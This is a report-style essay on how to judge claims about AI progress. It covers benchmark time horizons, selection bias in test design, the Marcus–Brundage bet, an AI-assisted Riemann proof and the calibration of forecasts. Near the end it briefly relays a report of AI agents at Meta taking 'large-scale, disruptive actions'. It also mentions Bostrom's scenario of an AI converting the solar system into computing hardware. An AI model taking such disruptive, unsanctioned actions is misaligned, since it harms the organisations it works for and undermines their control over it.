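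*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees when its employees give the same model real tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models of September 2026, he puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

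Naam extrapolated his benchmark figures from a general index of model ability; they are not METR's own measurements. The two kinds of task are also timed differently. METR's contractors are new to each project, and a job that takes a newcomer five hours might take an experienced employee one hour. If a company times its own employees, the horizons it measures will therefore look shorter, even for identical work.

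Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible as described, an objection that Naam takes up in an addendum. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, a model would need to succeed at

$$\frac{0.80}{0.85} \approx 94\%$$

of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. Still, these corrections would have to be very large to close a gap of 33 times, and OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. METR's chart is good evidence that models are improving quickly at well-specified software tasks. It is a poor guide to how long anyone can leave a model alone with ordinary office work.

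### Tests built from what models get wrong

Both sides rely on benchmarks that researchers deliberately built around what AI models get wrong or can't do. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that AI could answer. Kelly and colleagues kept a simple question only if at least one model in their panel got it wrong. METR says that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

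A low first score is therefore almost no evidence of a limit. If a teacher set an exam using only questions that last year's class had failed, that class would look hopeless. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% on Humanity's First Exam understates how reliable the model is on ordinary simple questions, though nobody knows by how much.

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also exaggerates progress. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and researchers keep only the questions it gets wrong on one attempt. Its score on that attempt is necessarily zero, but if its failures were random, it would score 70% on a second attempt without having improved. This effect can't account for a rise from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2, but it may account for some of the first gains on a new test.

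Retiring solved benchmarks also biases the evidence. Once models reach 95%, researchers stop reporting the test and write a harder one, so the tests in current use are those on which AI still does badly. A sceptic who cites only current tests could truthfully report poor scores every year while models kept improving. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by counting every solved test as a step towards AGI, even if the tests all covered the same few skills.

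Comparing how long AI takes to reach a high score on successive tests avoids some of this. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and AI took about five years to reach 85% on it. ARC-AGI-2 took about 21 months. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with its own company's software less than six months after the test came out, although it hadn't passed 85% with the standard software. Since the organizers designed each version to be harder for AI than the last, the shorter times are better evidence of progress than any single score.

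Another remedy is to choose tasks without first checking whether AI can do them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come closer to this because they start from work that somebody was paid to do. If researchers drew new tasks from the same kinds of work every year and kept reporting the results after models did well, people could see how much of that work AI can do and which parts it still can't.

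## Results named in advance that would refute the claims

Choosing the test before seeing the results matters even more when somebody says that AI will never do something. If a critic claims that no AI will ever write a great novel, another year of bad AI novels is consistent with his claim, but equally consistent with a first great one in 2030. Only a success could refute the claim, and only if he has said beforehand what he would accept as a great novel. Optimists who predict AGI without giving a date have a similar problem, because no delay can prove them wrong.

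### How both sides avoid losing

Critics can redefine a skill once a machine has it. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, recalls that people once thought chess too complex for any machine. After computers had beaten the best players at chess and then Go, people still felt sure that no computer would compose poetry. Changing the test can be honest, as when Deep Blue's narrowness showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. But a critic who changes the test should admit that a machine passed the old one, and should name the new one before a machine passes it.

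Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded his bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He had doubted that they could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but said that their solutions to open mathematical problems had changed his mind.

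Marcus was right about where AI would improve fastest, but he badly underestimated how far it would get. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), he accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. After the proof, Marcus pointed out that he had also predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

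Optimists more often move the date of their predictions. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says Musk only pushed back the date, but the new prediction is also narrower because it leaves out physical work. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply.

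A definition of AGI can also be too narrow from the start. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, and expected his company to have it by the end of 2025, which it did not. Claude probably meets his definition, given its Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a system could meet it and still be unable to plan a holiday.

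### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a more careful test with Marcus on December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

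At those odds, an ordinary bettor would need to win 91% of the time to break even. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result determines only who directs the $22,000. Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. The judges also have to consider the resources used, and the suggested limit is about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The two men left out robotics.

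In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. He is a party to the bet, and he wrote this before the autumn's largest mathematical results. In the table, "open" means the evidence doesn't settle the question, so AI may already be able to do some of these tasks.

| Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and the jokes, and summarize it accurately without spoilers | Open; misread images remain a common source of errors |
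| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Open |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions | Open; models differ greatly in how often they invent facts |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly shown, on the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
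| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Partly shown, where software can check the result |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human involvement | Not shown; blind trials have used passages and short stories |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Open |
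| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Disputable, because of the autumn's proofs |
| 10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify | Probably close, but the agreed test is strict |

Task 9 could cause the most argument. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the Riemann proof hardly meets the condition of little human involvement. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations comes closer. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. But the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, about ten times the suggested limit. Even if somebody repeated the result within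 that limit, the judges would still have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery and whether this one shifted a paradigm.

The test suggested in a later clarification of task 10 is to give a system 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and require it to convert all 20. A model that converts 95% of papers would have about a 36% chance of passing, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The autumn's Lean proofs don't show whether models can pass, because nobody picked 20 published papers in advance for them to convert.

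Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is relevant to task 6. It describes models completing very large software jobs when the results are easy and inexpensive to check. The 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof is an extreme case of such work, because checkers could compare it with an exact formal statement. A shopkeeper who asks for a stock-tracking program doesn't provide such a statement, so even deciding what counts as a bug takes judgment. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post also objected that 10,000 lines of a compiler are far harder to write than 10,000 lines of an ordinary website.

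Another reader objected that the bet seems open to cherry-picking, since a system might write one clean legal brief by luck. Suppose 1% of a model's citations are false and each brief has 30 citations. If the errors are independent, about 74% of its briefs will contain no false citations, but the chance of 20 such briefs in a row is about 0.2%. The bet's terms set a number of trials for proofs but not for briefs, so the result could depend on how many briefs the judges choose to test.

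The scoring also means that a win for Marcus could be weaker evidence than a win for Brundage. Brundage wins only if AI succeeds at at least eight of the ten tasks, which must include one or more of tasks 7, 8 and 9, which hardly any human could do. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But Marcus would win if AI performed the other seven tasks and failed these three, and we would learn little from that result about whether AI matches an ordinary adult.

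### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

People treated the Riemann hypothesis as a landmark for AI long before a machine helped prove it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mentions a scenario in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Torres reports that in November 2026 Sutherland compiled Alpöge's code himself and called the proof "an historic moment".

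Few people expected it so soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. As late as August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to a solution than a week earlier. In October, Tao suggested 2050.

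On Metaculus, the central estimate for when anyone would produce a proof was in the 2040s in July and had moved to 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it about a proof within a 40-day window. It gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

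The proof's implications outside mathematics are unclear, because people had named the result without agreeing on which other abilities should come with it. Williams says the proof could mean that superintelligence is close, but that we could also live in a world where AI solves the toughest mathematical problems and struggles to plan a wedding. To tell these possibilities apart, somebody would have had to predict, before the proof, how well a system that could prove the hypothesis would plan a wedding.

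Häggström cites the reply that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. That could be true, but anyone can say it after any success. Nate Soares accepted the point and answered that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too.

### What a missed forecast shows

In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question about an AI solving a Millennium problem by itself, was December 2035. This means the forecasters saw an even chance of it happening before then. They gave a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030, so an early success would have surprised them, but they had not ruled it out.

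One miss also can't show that a forecaster is generally unreliable, since events with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time. Judging reliability takes many forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts. Forecasting platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

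A surprise should still change how much we trust the theories behind the forecasts. Suppose one theory of AI gave a Riemann proof in 2026 a 0.5% chance and a rival theory gave it 10%. Someone who had put 80% on the first theory and 20% on the second should now put this much on the first:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.005}{0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.10} \approx 17\%$$

A critic who never gave a number avoids this calculation, but then the theory gets no credit for its successes either.

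Todd found that across 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters, AI experts and the public mostly expected slower progress than occurred. He includes himself, having given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five settled predictions had come true by September. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90% of code. This seems to show the opposite of Todd's finding, but the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and five is a very small sample.

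Todd's misses aren't independent evidence either, because he attributes many of them to a single cause, uncertainty in early 2025 over whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic output or employment, so the misses in mathematics don't show that every forecast about AI is too slow.

### Results that would refute or support each claim

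The four claims need different tests. Each test needs a fixed definition and, where possible, a date.

| Claim | Result that would refute it | Result that would support it | Has either occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI output today is mediocre | Experts judge a random sample of current AI answers blind and rate most of them at least as good as competent professionals' work on the same requests | The experts rate most of the answers clearly worse | Partly supported for fiction by experts' judgments of prompted 2024 models, but general readers preferred the AI |
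| Generative models have a quality ceiling | A model's work equals the best human work in the field, and a second expert panel agrees | Several generations of models improve elsewhere but stay at the same level in this field, even with fine-tuning and selection | Refuted in mathematics; neither result yet for novels |
| Current methods cannot reach AGI | A system that uses only methods on a list fixed in December 2026 scores 100% on the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues | Much more training and computation bring no progress for three years on the abilities that are still missing | Neither |
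| No machine will ever reach AGI | Any machine, built by any method, scores 100% on that test | A valid proof of impossibility, since failures alone can't show "never" | Neither; the published arguments have serious gaps |

The third test needs a fixed list of methods because laboratories keep adding new ones. A system that passed using a method invented in 2028 would refute the fourth claim but not the third. Independent auditors would have to inspect the system, since companies rarely disclose all their methods.

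### A fair trial for a novel

A test of whether AI can write prize-calibre novels should cover whole books and leave the choice of story to the model. It could work like this:

1. The organizers specify only the genre and a length of about 100,000 words. They accept the first 20 novels that the model submits. It may plan, redraft and discard as much as it likes, but no person chooses between its drafts.
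2. Twenty novelists with major prize nominations supply unpublished manuscripts in the same genres, so that the judges can't recognize them.
3. A copy editor corrects spelling, grammar and factual slips in all 40 books, may not rewrite sentences for style, and records every change.
4. Novelists, critics and editors with experience of prize juries read complete books without knowing who wrote them. They judge quality and originality separately, and say only at the end which books they think a machine wrote.
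5. The organizers publish the rules beforehand and every verdict afterwards, including any run that they abandoned.

Reading ten of these novels would take a judge about 67 hours at 250 words a minute, so the trial would be expensive but feasible. If the organizers paired each AI novel with a human one and the two groups were equally good, the AI novels would win 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time.

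One outstanding AI novel would be enough to refute the claim of a ceiling on the quality of AI writing, but judges might overrate an ordinary novel by chance. If each ordinary novel has a 1% chance of being rated outstanding by a panel, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 20 will be, and the chance grows with every extra attempt. Having a second panel independently judge any novel the first rated outstanding would reduce the 18% to about 0.2%.

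### What should make optimists retreat

Optimists usually cite rising 50% time horizons, so they should also say what they expect at higher reliability. The post from Redwood Research predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is hours or days. If the 50% horizon were 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon were 20 hours, the ratio would be 100, compared with about 16 on the curve that METR's figures imply for GPT-5.

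A large gap between the 50% and 90% horizons doesn't refute the optimists as long as both keep growing. But if the 50% horizon doubled several times over two years while the 90% horizon stayed at 20 hours, they should give up the prediction that longer horizons will soon make AI a dependable worker. They would still have good reason to expect AI to excel wherever someone can easily discard its failures.

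They should also revise their view if gains stay confined to work that software can check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. It describes attempts to measure that gap by having AI managers run a real cafe and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If two more generations of models improved greatly at proofs and code but ran the shop no better, and experts in blind reviews saw no improvement in the contracts or lessons the models wrote, that would be strong evidence against the view that skill at checkable work carries over to everything else.

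So far AI has made at least one clear gain outside mathematics and code, in forecasting, though the best people keep a small lead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Evidence from companies is less encouraging. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Meta abandoned a plan to reorganize around AI that included cutting some teams by 60%. *The Wire* relays an Ars Technica report of agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because one company's failure could be due to bad management.

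An employee of Epoch AI set a useful example by forecasting, with dates and probabilities, when AI would be able to do parts of his own job. One task was to analyse some data and write a publishable article about it, with two rounds of comments from staff. Claude Opus 4.5's attempt had so many problems that he would have preferred to start again. He gave AI a 5% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2028 or early 2029.

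Missing one such date would prove little, because he gave AI only an even chance of meeting it. But if optimists made ten such forecasts for unrelated tasks and their probabilities were right, the chance of AI missing all ten dates would be $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000.
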